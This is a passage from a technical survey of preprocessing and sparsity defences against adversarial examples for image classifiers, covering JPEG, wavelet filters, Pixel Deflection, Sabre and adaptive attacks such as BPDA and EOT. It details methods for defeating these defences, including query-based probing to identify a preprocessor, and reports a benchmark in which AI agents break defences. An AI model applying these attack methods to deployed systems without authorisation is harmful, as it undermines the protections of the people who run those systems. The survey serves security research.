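So far the attacker has treated the set of coefficients the filter keeps as fixed. When the filter keeps the K largest, the attacker can also change which coefficients are kept, and a very small perturbation may be enough to do so.

The strip (8, 5, 5, 4) has Haar coefficients 11, 2, 2.12 and 0.71. A filter that keeps the two largest retains 11, which measures the overall average, and 2.12, which measures the difference between the first two pixels. It returns (7, 4, 5.5, 5.5), which scores 1 with the usual weights and b = 2. If an attacker raises the second pixel from 5 to 5.2, the 2.12 falls to 1.98, and the coefficient that compares the left pair with the right pair rises from 2 to 2.1. The filter then keeps the left-right coefficient instead and returns (6.6, 6.6, 4.5, 4.5), which scores −0.4.

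With the filter, the change moved the score by 1.4 and flipped the label, whereas without the filter it would have moved the score by 0.2, from 6 to 5.8. The gradient through the current projection predicts a movement of only 0.35, because it is calculated as if the filter keeps the same two coefficients.

Photographs offer many such swaps. In the illustrative photograph from the earlier sections, whose k-th largest coefficient is 250/k, a filter that keeps 2,500 coefficients has its cut-off at 0.1, and 227 of those it keeps lie between 0.10 and 0.11. An attacker can lower each of these by 0.01 and raise the next 227 by the same amount, so that the filter drops the first group and keeps the second. In a five-level Haar basis, this moves no pixel by more than 0.03, which is just inside the budget of 8/255. The perturbation has a squared size of 0.045, but the resulting change in the filter's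 output has a squared size of about 5, which is more than a hundred times as large and twice what a full-budget perturbation with random signs gets through the same filter.

Each swap removes or restores a detail already in the photograph, with its own sign and roughly its own size, so the attacker can choose only which details change. Whether these changes alter the label depends on the classifier. Soft thresholding with a fixed threshold avoids such abrupt changes.

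The ordinary gradient does not account for these swaps, so an attacker has to look for them, for example by recomputing the kept set within each step. The version of PGD that does this was the strongest of Gopalakrishnan's three on the filtered digit classifier.

### Attacking with queries alone

A filter hinders attackers more when they can only send images and read labels, because they have no gradient to follow. Many of the random changes they try lie in directions that the filter deletes. The label then stays the same, even if the change would have altered it without the filter, and the attacker has wasted a query.

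Trial changes made of low-frequency waves avoid much of this waste. Guo and colleagues drew the random steps of the Boundary Attack from low frequencies only, and the median number of queries for a successful attack on an ImageNet network fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Low frequencies also reduced the queries from 22,389 to 12,444 for a different attack, which used the network's loss, changed each pixel by at most 0.03 and aimed for a specified wrong label. The original Boundary Attack made no progress when JPEG compression or coarser brightness levels came before the classifier. The low-frequency version got past both, even though the attacker didn't know which one was in use. *GSBA^K* (2025) still uses this shortcut, drawing its trial changes from the lowest-frequency 6.25% of cosine waves.

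In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini describe two ways an attacker can use knowledge of the exact preprocessor. If the system shrinks or crops its input, the attacker searches among the small images that the classifier receives, then computes the full-size image nearest the original that the preprocessor reduces to the chosen one. If the system rounds or compresses its input, the attacker runs every trial image through a copy of the preprocessor before sending it, so that the search favours changes that survive preprocessing.

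The next table shows the average distance to the nearest adversarial image that HopSkipJump, a query attack, found for an ImageNet network. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The average distance was 3.6 with no preprocessor.

| Preprocessor | Attacker ignores it | Attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side | 16.5 | 3.7 |
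| Rounding brightness to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A neural network that removes noise | 24.4 | 10.5 |

With JPEG, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than with no preprocessor, possibly because rounding can enlarge a small change, as it did with the coefficient that went from 20 to 30. The neural denoiser held up best of the four, although knowing about it still cut the distance by more than half. Extra queries don't make up for not knowing the preprocessor. The distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacks still needed larger changes.

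The attacker can find out which preprocessor is in use by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change that reaches the classifier will change one of these labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in a way that this preprocessor would cancel. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. Sitawarin and colleagues needed an average of 70 queries to identify a JPEG setting and 632 to identify an arbitrary resizing. They didn't try wavelet filters, but the same test should work for a filter that deletes a known set of patterns. The attacker would add some of those patterns and check whether the labels change. The method works only if the attacker's guesses include the true preprocessor.

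### Whether perturbations are naturally high-frequency

Filters that delete fine detail would be better justified if adversarial perturbations were inherently fine detail, and several recent defence papers report that they are. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plotted the spectra of common attacks and found most of their strength at high frequencies, although the spectra differed considerably between attacks. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applied a wavelet transform to attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and found most of the perturbation in the detail subbands.

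Part of this result would appear with any noise. One level of a wavelet transform puts three quarters of all coefficients in its detail subbands, so a perturbation with random signs has about 75% of its energy there. The choice of measure also affects the result. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) expresses the damage as a percentage of the image's amplitude at each frequency. Photographs have roughly a tenth as much amplitude at 100 cycles as at 10, so the same absolute change is about ten times larger as a percentage at the higher frequency. Even a perturbation spread equally over all frequencies therefore looks concentrated in the high ones.

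The best evidence that perturbations aren't always high-frequency comes from Maiya and colleagues, who measured which cosine frequencies PGD uses against the same kind of network trained on different data. These were mostly high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle ones for ImageNet networks. The difference remained when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, changed the architecture or limited the squared error instead of the change to each pixel. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also found that an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Maiya and colleagues think the belief in high-frequency perturbations took hold because many early successes of blurring and JPEG were on CIFAR-10.

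The frequencies an attack uses also depend on how the network was trained. Adversarial training moved the attack on CIFAR-10 networks from high frequencies to low ones, and *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found the same low-frequency concentration in another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. A likely reason, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), is that adversarial training mainly increases the size of the high-frequency change needed to alter a label, so the network becomes more vulnerable to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that architecture matters too, with the harmful part of a perturbation lying in middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks and in low and middle frequencies for transformers.

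All these studies describe attacks with no restriction on frequency, but an informed attacker can choose which frequencies to use. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using PGD confined to either low or high frequencies with a budget of 8/255. Both versions were highly effective. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the internal code of an image generator instead of pixels, and its perturbations lie almost entirely at the lowest frequencies. A measured spectrum therefore helps predict how well a filter will work against attackers who ignore the filter, but a defender can't rely on it once the attacker knows what the filter removes.

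### What the filter costs the attacker

The filter does leave the attacker with fewer useful directions, which can matter a lot on small images. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, restricting the perturbation to fewer and fewer low-frequency waves. The network mislabelled 12.9% of unattacked images.

| Share of cosine waves allowed | Attack success rate |
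|---|---|
| 100% | 54.6% |
| 56% | 48.1% |
| 25% | 46.4% |
| 6.3% | 37.0% |
| 1.6% | 26.5% |

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an attack on ImageNet photographs succeeded every time using the same 1.6% of the waves. The networks and attacks were different, but image size probably explains much of the contrast, because 1.6% of the waves leaves 2,352 numbers to vary in a large photograph and only 48 in a CIFAR-10 image. But such a filter also reduces the defender's accuracy more on images that small.

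Computing time is a smaller obstacle. BPDA needs extra steps, and Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 per image. EOT multiplies the work by the number of random draws, so 100 steps with ten draws each require 1,000 gradients. That is practical for an attacker with a copy of the model, but much less so for one who pays for every query.

Low-frequency perturbations can also be easier to see than fine-grained ones. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at 16/255, although people would still have recognised the pictures. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also says that people can notice low-frequency attacks even when the perturbation is small. Maiya and colleagues disagree for larger pictures, reporting that people couldn't see the low-frequency perturbations in their ImageNet experiments, which used a budget of 4/255.

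## JPEG, wavelet denoising and spectral filters under test

Designers of preprocessing defences have usually tested them against attackers who didn't know a filter was there. Outside researchers who did know have since tested several of these defences and got very different results.

### JPEG compression

JPEG was an obvious first candidate, because it already deletes small coefficients and runs on almost any computer. Shaham and colleagues set out its steps. The encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes the cosine transform of each block, divides every coefficient y by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by q again, so the coefficient comes back as

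$$\hat{y} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(y/q)$$

JPEG rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its step size q, so coefficients smaller than q/2 in magnitude become zero, as in hard thresholding. High-frequency coefficients usually have larger steps than low-frequency ones because people notice errors in them less. A quality setting between 1 and 100 scales all the steps together.

The table below is calculated directly from the argument about l1 norms, applied to JPEG's brightness channel with the standard step sizes of common JPEG software and a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels. A perturbation with random signs adds about 8 levels of noise to every coefficient.

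| Quality | Wave | Step size | Change needed to lift a zero coefficient | Largest change an attacker can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Slowest horizontal | 6 | 3 | 58 |
| 75 | Fastest diagonal | 50 | 25 | 53 |
| 23 | Slowest horizontal | 24 | 12 | 58 |
| 23 | Fastest diagonal | 215 | 107.5 | 53 |

At quality 75, JPEG removes most random noise from the highest-frequency waves but lets most of it through in the lowest. An attacker who matches the signs of the perturbation to those of a wave can get past the rounding in both. At quality 23, the attacker can no longer create a high-frequency diagonal wave where the image had none, but can still easily alter the low-frequency waves. The protection at high frequencies is similar to that of the two finest Haar levels.

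Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy studied JPEG as a defence in 2016, and Das and colleagues followed in 2017. Prakash and colleagues report that the 2016 study found an 8% loss of accuracy on clean images, and that the 2017 study defeated more attacks by compressing harder, which lowered clean accuracy further.

### Five transforms and a 60% result

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues thought JPEG and similar filters were too simple to remove enough of a perturbation. They also objected to defences built into a network's training, because these assume a particular attacker and so violate Kerckhoffs' principle. They wanted a filter that would still work when the attacker had some information about it. They tested five transforms on ImageNet, and Athalye and colleagues later attacked all five.

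| Transform | What it does | Method of the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each pixel to one of 8 brightness levels | BPDA |
| JPEG | Compresses at quality 75 | BPDA |
| Total variance minimisation | Drops half the pixels at random and fits the smoothest picture to the rest | EOT and BPDA |
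| Image quilting | Rebuilds the picture from 5 by 5 patches of clean photographs | EOT and BPDA |

In the original tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the filter. The network was a ResNet-50 that labels 76% of unaltered images correctly. Without retraining, it labelled 40–60% of attacked images correctly when the defence used random crops, and 30–40% when it used variance minimisation or quilting. Training the network on transformed images improved these results. The best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers who had the network's weights and 90% of those by attackers who did not.

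Guo and colleagues attributed this success to the best transforms having no usable gradient and involving chance. They thought it particularly important that the attacker didn't know the random draws. The attacks they tried that took the transforms into account failed. BPDA deals with the missing gradient, and EOT deals with the randomness. Athalye and colleagues reproduced accuracy of over 60% for the strongest transforms, using an Inception-v3 network. Their own attack then reduced it to 0% at the smallest perturbation size in the original study, and made the network give every image whatever wrong label they chose. The perturbation limit applied to the total squared change, so the figure isn't directly comparable with l-infinity results.

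Quilting had looked especially promising because it builds its output entirely from patches of clean photographs. An attacker can't insert altered pixels, but can still influence which clean patches are used, because the defence picks each patch by its resemblance to the attacked image. A filter that keeps the K largest coefficients has a similar weakness, since an attacker can change which of the photograph's own details survive. Quilting's designers told Athalye and colleagues that it may hold up better against an attacker who lacks full details of the process, presumably including the database of patches.

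A defence that resizes each image at random and pads it with blank pixels proved just as weak. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more resizings as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to reduce accuracy to 0% within an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

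### A comparison at three levels of knowledge

Shaham and colleagues compared basis-function filters on the same networks: a Fourier low-pass filter, a coarser wavelet approximation, soft thresholding, JPEG at quality 23 and principal component analysis (PCA), which derives its patterns from the image itself. They ran PCA both on the whole image and on patches of 13 by 13 pixels.

The least informed attacker computed perturbations on one network, Inception-v3, and used them against another, Inception-v4. Perturbations below about 8% of the image's overall size barely reduced Inception-v4's accuracy, and no filter helped against them. Filtering may well have done net harm at these sizes, since soft thresholding lowered Inception-v4's clean accuracy from 96.7% to 94.1% and JPEG lowered it to 91.2%. Above 8%, JPEG did best against the gradient sign attacks but poorly against the Carlini–Wagner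 attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Soft thresholding helped against that attack and against the many-step version of the gradient sign method.

The second attacker had the target network's gradients but didn't know about the filter. JPEG mostly matched or beat the other filters against this attacker. Soft thresholding and the patch version of PCA did better only against large one-step perturbations. PCA also lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 79.6% for the whole-image version and 73.0% for the patch version. The researchers had tuned every filter for this attacker, so these results are a best case for the filters.

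JPEG also performed best against the third attacker, who knew the filter. However, Shaham and colleagues ran both of their attacks, BPDA and their own filtered gradient attack, for only a single step. BPDA usually needs many steps, so surviving one step is very weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues ran BPDA for enough steps to defeat JPEG at quality 75. Compression at quality 23 might resist somewhat longer, but it still lets through large changes to low-frequency waves.

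### Pixel Deflection

Prakash and colleagues knew that an attacker can differentiate through a smooth filter, so they designed a defence with a step that has no gradient. Pixel Deflection picks a random pixel and replaces it with another from a small square around it. It repeats this 100 times, which changes roughly one pixel in a thousand. It uses a heat map of the regions the network associates with its five most likely labels to direct most replacements towards the background. The method then converts the image to brightness and colour channels, applies soft thresholding with BayesShrink to the wavelet coefficients, and transforms the result back.

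The researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly before any attack, and took a majority vote over ten random runs. They also measured the components separately. In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the defence.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG only | Wavelet denoising only | Pixel replacement only | Replacement and denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
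| None | 100% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Gradient sign, one step | 20.0% | 49.1% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Gradient sign, many steps | 14.1% | 49.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 67.8% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Wavelet denoising on its own appears to work very well against Carlini–Wagner but poorly against the gradient sign attacks, where JPEG does better. Random replacement provides most of the protection, and denoising adds one to four percentage points.

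The choice of threshold mattered more. With pixel replacement, BayesShrink left 98.9% of clean images correctly labelled, the universal threshold 96.1% and SureShrink 92.1%. Hard thresholding left only 39.5%, so its threshold must have been far too high for these images. BayesShrink also performed best against every attack in the study. An informed attacker would reverse that advantage, because BayesShrink lowers its threshold when a structured perturbation fills a subband.

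### Why the smallest perturbations are the easiest to undo

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both search for the smallest change that alters an image's label. The altered image therefore lies just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can restore the original label.

On the four-pixel strip, the clean score is −2 and the worst perturbation of size 1 per pixel adds 7. The smallest successful attack uses just over 2/7 of that perturbation and brings the score barely above zero, so a filter that removes a few percent of it restores the right label. An attacker who uses the full budget raises the score to 5, and the filter then has to remove more than 71% of the perturbation.

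The Carlini–Wagner attack has a margin setting, κ, which is how far the wrong label's score must exceed the right one's. Shaham and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both set it to zero. They then strengthened the finished perturbations by multiplying them by a constant, which moves the image further past the decision boundary but doesn't search for a better direction.

The size of the perturbation can't explain the contrast in the table. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were slightly larger than those of the many-step gradient sign attack, at 4% of the image's size compared with 3%. Distance past the boundary probably explains more, but not everything. Prakash and colleagues describe the many-step attack as stopping once it finds an adversarial image, so its results should also lie near the boundary. That fits the 82.4% that random replacement recovered, but not the 31.2% for wavelet denoising.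 Some of the remaining difference may come from which frequencies the perturbation occupies. Prakash and colleagues doubted that it was mostly high-frequency, and BayesShrink removes little from subbands with strong image content.

### What was left of Pixel Deflection

Prakash and colleagues left PGD out of their tests, saying it doesn't scale well to large images. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD against the designers' own code, using BPDA to handle the pixel replacement. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at ε = 4/255, a tighter limit than in the original paper. When they aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, they succeeded on 97% of images. They counted an attack as successful only if the randomised defence gave that label at least 90% of the time.

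The identity function closely approximates a step that changes one pixel in a thousand, which helps explain why the attack needed no new technique. The same note covers a trained denoiser, the High-level Representation Guided Denoiser. It has an ordinary gradient, so unmodified PGD through the whole system reduced accuracy to 0%.

Part of the disagreement was over the term "white-box". Prakash and colleagues applied it to their setting because the attacker could see the classifier's weights, but Athalye and Carlini reserve it for an attacker who can also see the defence. Carlini and David Wagner had earlier defined an attacker unaware of the defence, but only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. Athalye and Carlini add that many published schemes already resist such an attacker, and that even someone without access to the model would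 consider that a defence might be present.

### Sabre

By 2024 these attacks were standard, and anyone proposing a new defence had to claim that it survived them. Diallo and Patras (2024) made that claim for *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference. Sabre filters the input's spectrum with a filter adapted to that input, then reconstructs the result with a neural network.

In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Nicholas Carlini identified two of the paper's results that couldn't be right. One was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of that size can turn every digit into the same flat grey, so no defence can keep a ten-class classifier's accuracy above about 10%.

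The other was an accuracy of 94% under attack, higher than the 83% without one. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence raises accuracy by removing noise from the input. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the image unchanged would be a more effective attack than those in the paper, so those must be very weak.

The fault was one line in the evaluation code that wrapped Sabre's whole transform in BPDA, which replaced the transform's gradient with that of the identity. But the transform already had a usable gradient and changed the image too much for the identity to be a good substitute. Carlini reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that accuracy under attack fell to 0% when the wrapper was removed.

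Diallo and Patras said that the first code release had been incomplete and published another. It contained a rounding step that the paper hadn't described. The code sets the precision from the attacker's budget:

$$d = \max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1,\ 1\right),\ 0\right)$$

where d is the number of decimal places. At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, d is 0 and every pixel becomes pure black or pure white. At 8/255, d is 1 and brightness has 11 possible values.

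Rounding offers real protection on digits. A blank pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0, and a fully inked pixel is equally safe, so the attacker can flip only the grey pixels at the edges of the stroke. CIFAR-10 pixels take many different values. If these were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 63% of the pixels over a rounding boundary, and each would then jump by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

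The second evaluation had the opposite fault from the first. Its code left out the BPDA wrapper, which rounding needs because it has no useful gradient. Carlini added the wrapper and broke the defence, again by changing one line. Diallo and Patras then said that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment. A third version followed about two months later with some 300 changed lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one of them.

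Diallo and Patras said they hadn't described the extra components because these weren't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini's objection to this is hard to answer. If the defence fails without a component, the paper needed to describe it, and if the component is unnecessary, adding it can't have repaired the defence. The episode also supports a rule that Athalye and colleagues set out in 2018. An adaptive attack has to come after the designers have fixed every detail of a defence, and any later change calls for a new attack.

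### Warning signs and their limits

Carlini could tell from the published graphs that the evaluation had gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues had listed five such signs of masked gradients. Besides the two already mentioned, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and an unlimited attack that fails on some images, they are these:

- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
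- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Each of them reveals an attack that has missed something, since a competent search with more information or more room should never do worse.

Thermometer encoding, a preprocessor that replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, showed the first of the three. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack at ε = 0.031, but perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower it to 30%, which is below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

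Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues constructed a counterexample to show that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness mainly to obfuscated gradients.

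The sparsifying front end on MNIST passes some of the checks, since its accuracy falls as the budget rises and iterative attacks beat one-step ones. Random restarts still uncovered many more errors, so passing these checks is only weak evidence that an attack has found most of them.

The checks therefore work well for rejecting a claim but poorly for confirming one. They are also easy to run, so it is odd that reviewers miss the failures. Carlini points to a paper at the previous year's IEEE S&P that reported an attack success rate of only about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though a change of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other.

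### New filters and automated attackers

Stalder and three co-authors, in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), add Gaussian noise and apply a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness. They argue that the two measures work by different mechanisms, and that each gives modest protection alone but together they give more than the sum of the two. Prakash and colleagues had earlier tried a bilateral filter after pixel replacement. It averaged 78.1% over their six attacks, compared with 87.5% for wavelet denoising, again with an attacker unaware of the defence. No outside group seems to have re-evaluated the 2026 defence yet. A proper test would backpropagate through the bilateral filter and average the gradients over the noise, as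 EOT does.

A few people have done much of this re-evaluation. By his own count, Carlini alone has broken more than 30 published defences. Most of the attacks apply known techniques to someone else's code, so an AI agent might be able to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 75 defences, each of which the agent has to break without human help. Some come from real research code, and the others are homework-style exercises like those in security competitions.

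| Attacker | Homework-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows come from the ICML 2025 summary of *AutoAdvExBench*, and the ensemble's scores come from the paper's final version. The two Claude models were nearly equal on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Coping with untidy research code therefore seems harder than knowing the attacks. A single misplaced wrapper in such code can hide a defence's weakness, as it did in Sabre. The scores are for 2025 models, and current agents would probably break more. A defence that an agent fails to break may still be weak, because human experts had already broken many that these agents could not.

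## Adding robust training and certificates to a sparse transform

Most of the filters in the previous section were placed in front of classifiers trained only on clean images, and much of their apparent strength came from gradients that the attacks couldn't use. Sparsity might still help when attacks can use the gradients. A defender could train the network on attacked images with a transform in place, or use the small number of kept coefficients to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

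### What adversarial training already does

Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the loss small under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|e\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+e),\, y)\right]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum. For a linear classifier with true label y = ±1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training favours weights that give a large margin with a small l1 norm.

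Putting a fixed projection P in front of a linear classifier only changes its weights from w to P(w), and adversarial training could have found those weights without the filter. A deep network can absorb the projection into its first layer if that layer connects to every pixel, and a convolutional network can approximate it. So a fixed projection probably can't raise the best robust accuracy that training could reach in principle. It might still steer training towards weights that work better on new images, but only experiments can settle that. Thresholding isn't linear, so this argument doesn't strictly apply to it.

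Adversarial training has improved a great deal since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. These were its best entries in July 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
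|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The newest model on the benchmark dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

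All three leaders use a sparsity method called MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained network and replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself. This is thresholding towards the average instead of zero, applied inside the network rather than to the image. When its designers first added it to the leading models, robust accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet, so the models already had nearly all of their robustness. Because the step is flat near the average, some of the one-point gain on CIFAR-10 could be gradient masking, though Square Attack offers a partial check.

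### Training the preprocessor as well

A preprocessor can make an adversarially trained classifier much less robust. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put each of three trained denoisers in front of such a classifier and attacked the whole system with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifier alone labelled 43.29% of attacked images correctly. With the denoisers, this fell to 27.35%, 13.71% and 7.86%. The High-level Representation Guided Denoiser had the lowest accuracy, and Athalye and Carlini had already broken it in front of an ordinarily trained network.

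The denoisers enlarged the perturbation. In one measurement, the average l1 distance between attacked and clean images rose from 7.51 before preprocessing to 18.68 afterwards. The designers had trained the denoisers on perturbations aimed at the classifier alone, so nothing in training discouraged this.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a denoiser on attacks against the whole system, keeping the classifier fixed. The denoiser's loss function penalised wrong labels, changes in the classifier's internal features and differences from the clean image. Accuracy under PGD recovered to 41.65%, still below that of the classifier alone. The same was true in all nine combinations of three adversarially trained classifiers and three attacks, but accuracy on clean images rose by about a percentage point.

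In a final version, they trained the denoiser and a classifier together, then placed the denoiser in front of the same three classifiers. Compared with using no preprocessor, it did better in four of the nine combinations, by at most 0.8 points, and worse in five, by at most 2.2. The comparison leaves out the classifier trained with the denoiser, where the denoiser might have done better. A neural denoiser is far more flexible than a wavelet filter, so it is discouraging that joint training only brought accuracy back to about what it was without a preprocessor.

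### Wavelets inside the network

Several groups have moved the transform from the image to the network's internal features, where training can adapt the other layers to it. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) replaces part of the pooling near the end of a wide residual network with a Haar step, which splits each feature map into one average and three detail subbands, then takes the mean of the four.

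That sum has an odd consequence. For a 2 by 2 block with values a, b, c and d, the four orthonormal Haar coefficients are

$$\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac12(a+b-c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b+c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b-c+d)$$

and they add up to 2a. The layer therefore returns a/2 and ignores the other three values (a different sign convention picks a different corner). It doesn't suppress fine detail at all, so any benefit must come from somewhere else.

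The measured benefit is tiny. On CIFAR-10, the wavelet network scored 51.77% against APGD-T, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and targets specific wrong labels. The closest comparison, a carefully tuned adversarially trained network without wavelets, scored 51.55%. The reported spreads between runs were 0.13 and 0.24 points, so the two scores are indistinguishable. The two networks were also close under BPDA. On CIFAR-100, the wavelet network outperformed every competitor under PGD, but the tuned network was not included in that comparison.

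Yan and colleagues also tested three earlier wavelet networks without adversarial training, which gives some idea of what the transform does alone. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation size of 0.031. The wavelet networks' accuracies were 24.35%, 23.09% and 9.94%, while a standard adversarially trained network's was 50.14%. Twenty steps is a weak test of a network that might mask its gradients, so the wavelet figures could well be too high.

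The best result for a frequency-based addition comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared various modules added to the same adversarially trained ResNet-18. One of them, FPCM, adjusts the low and high frequencies of the internal features separately. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 46.14% on CIFAR-10, and from 21.26% to 24.25% on CIFAR-100. RiFT, which fine-tunes part of the network and has no frequency step, did about as well on CIFAR-10 (46.21%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (22.75%), so the frequency module may help on CIFAR-100.

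The same experiment shows how easily results from a weaker attack can mislead. Two modules, CAS and CIFS, suppress the feature channels that seem most vulnerable, which is a kind of sparsity. Both raised accuracy under 20-step PGD but lowered it under the stronger AutoAttack. The researchers' own module, A3, rescales channels and raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but 3.0 under AutoAttack.

| Addition to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Without it | With it |
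|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser trained against the whole system (Zhou and colleagues) | PGD | 43.29% | 41.65% |
| Denoiser trained jointly with another classifier (Zhou and colleagues) | PGD | 43.29% | 43.89% |
| Haar pooling (Yan and colleagues) | APGD-T | 51.55% | 51.77% |
| FPCM, frequency adjustment (Gonçalves and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 46.14% |
| CAS, channel suppression (Gonçalves and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% |
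| CIFS, channel suppression (Gonçalves and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.65% |
| MeanSparse, feature thresholding | AutoAttack | 71.07% | 72.08% |

So under attacks that go through the whole system, the effect of these additions on CIFAR-10 ranges from slight harm to a gain of about two points. None of the experiments adversarially trains a classifier behind a wavelet threshold applied to the image itself, which would directly test the filters in the earlier sections. Results for similar designs give little reason to expect a large gain from such training.

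Thresholding inside a network can also make gradients unusable again. Gonçalves and colleagues give the example of k-WTA, a layer that keeps only the k largest activations, and whose apparent robustness turned out to depend on obfuscated gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) tries to rule this out for a network with soft-thresholding layers. It reports that robustness barely changed when BPDA replaced the slope of the threshold with that of the identity, and that the computed gradients match estimates from small changes to the input.

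Neither check is very strong. A flat function would pass the gradient comparison, because both numbers would be zero. Soft thresholding already has a usable slope above the threshold, so the identity may be a worse guide than the true gradient, as it was for Sabre. An attack with many restarts, or one that uses no gradients, would be a stronger test.

### Certificates from random noise

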